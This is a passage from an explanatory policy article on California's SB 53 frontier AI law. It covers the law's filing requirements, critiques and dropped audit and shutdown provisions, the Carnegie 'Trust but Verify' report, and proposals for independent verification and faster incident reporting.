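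A rule can reduce this risk by keeping the required records the same while allowing the tests to change. A dated test plan, the model version tested and a full list of test runs would be useful whatever test comes next, but the required tests would need regular revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about the thresholds that decide which companies a rule covers, saying lawmakers should be able to replace the measure, such as training computation, as well as the cutoff. SB 53 makes revision slow. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the final text dropped the attorney general's power to write detailed rules and instead has a state department send recommendations to the legislature.

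### Whether to go beyond SB 53

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify that companies comply. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough".

Legislators had considered stricter rules. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill once required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters removed them to satisfy opponents. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Critics called that technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Some opponents also object to much lighter rules. The White House, for example, fought a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports.

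*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026 by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, defends SB 53 as a first step. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave the public exposed by waiting. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The report also calls for California to build its testing capacity and ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives companies' filings. Dean Ball, who advised the project, has joined OpenAI.

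Their argument depends on what kind of evidence companies file. If five developers choose five different hacking tests and each summarises its results in its own way, a legislator will learn little about which model is most dangerous or whether the danger is growing. Standard records like Heron's would make the first step more useful without requiring lawmakers to decide yet how much risk is acceptable.

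California may soon require outside checks on these filings. In September, Newsom asked a group of experts to consider having independent organisations verify the frameworks, model reports and risk assessments that companies file, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The resulting recommendations would make these checks mandatory and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. That could happen if a company chose a lenient auditor and then used the favourable audit to limit its liability. Under California's new laws, an audit can already help a company's legal defence.

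The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra told CalMatters that he would move quickly to write "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".
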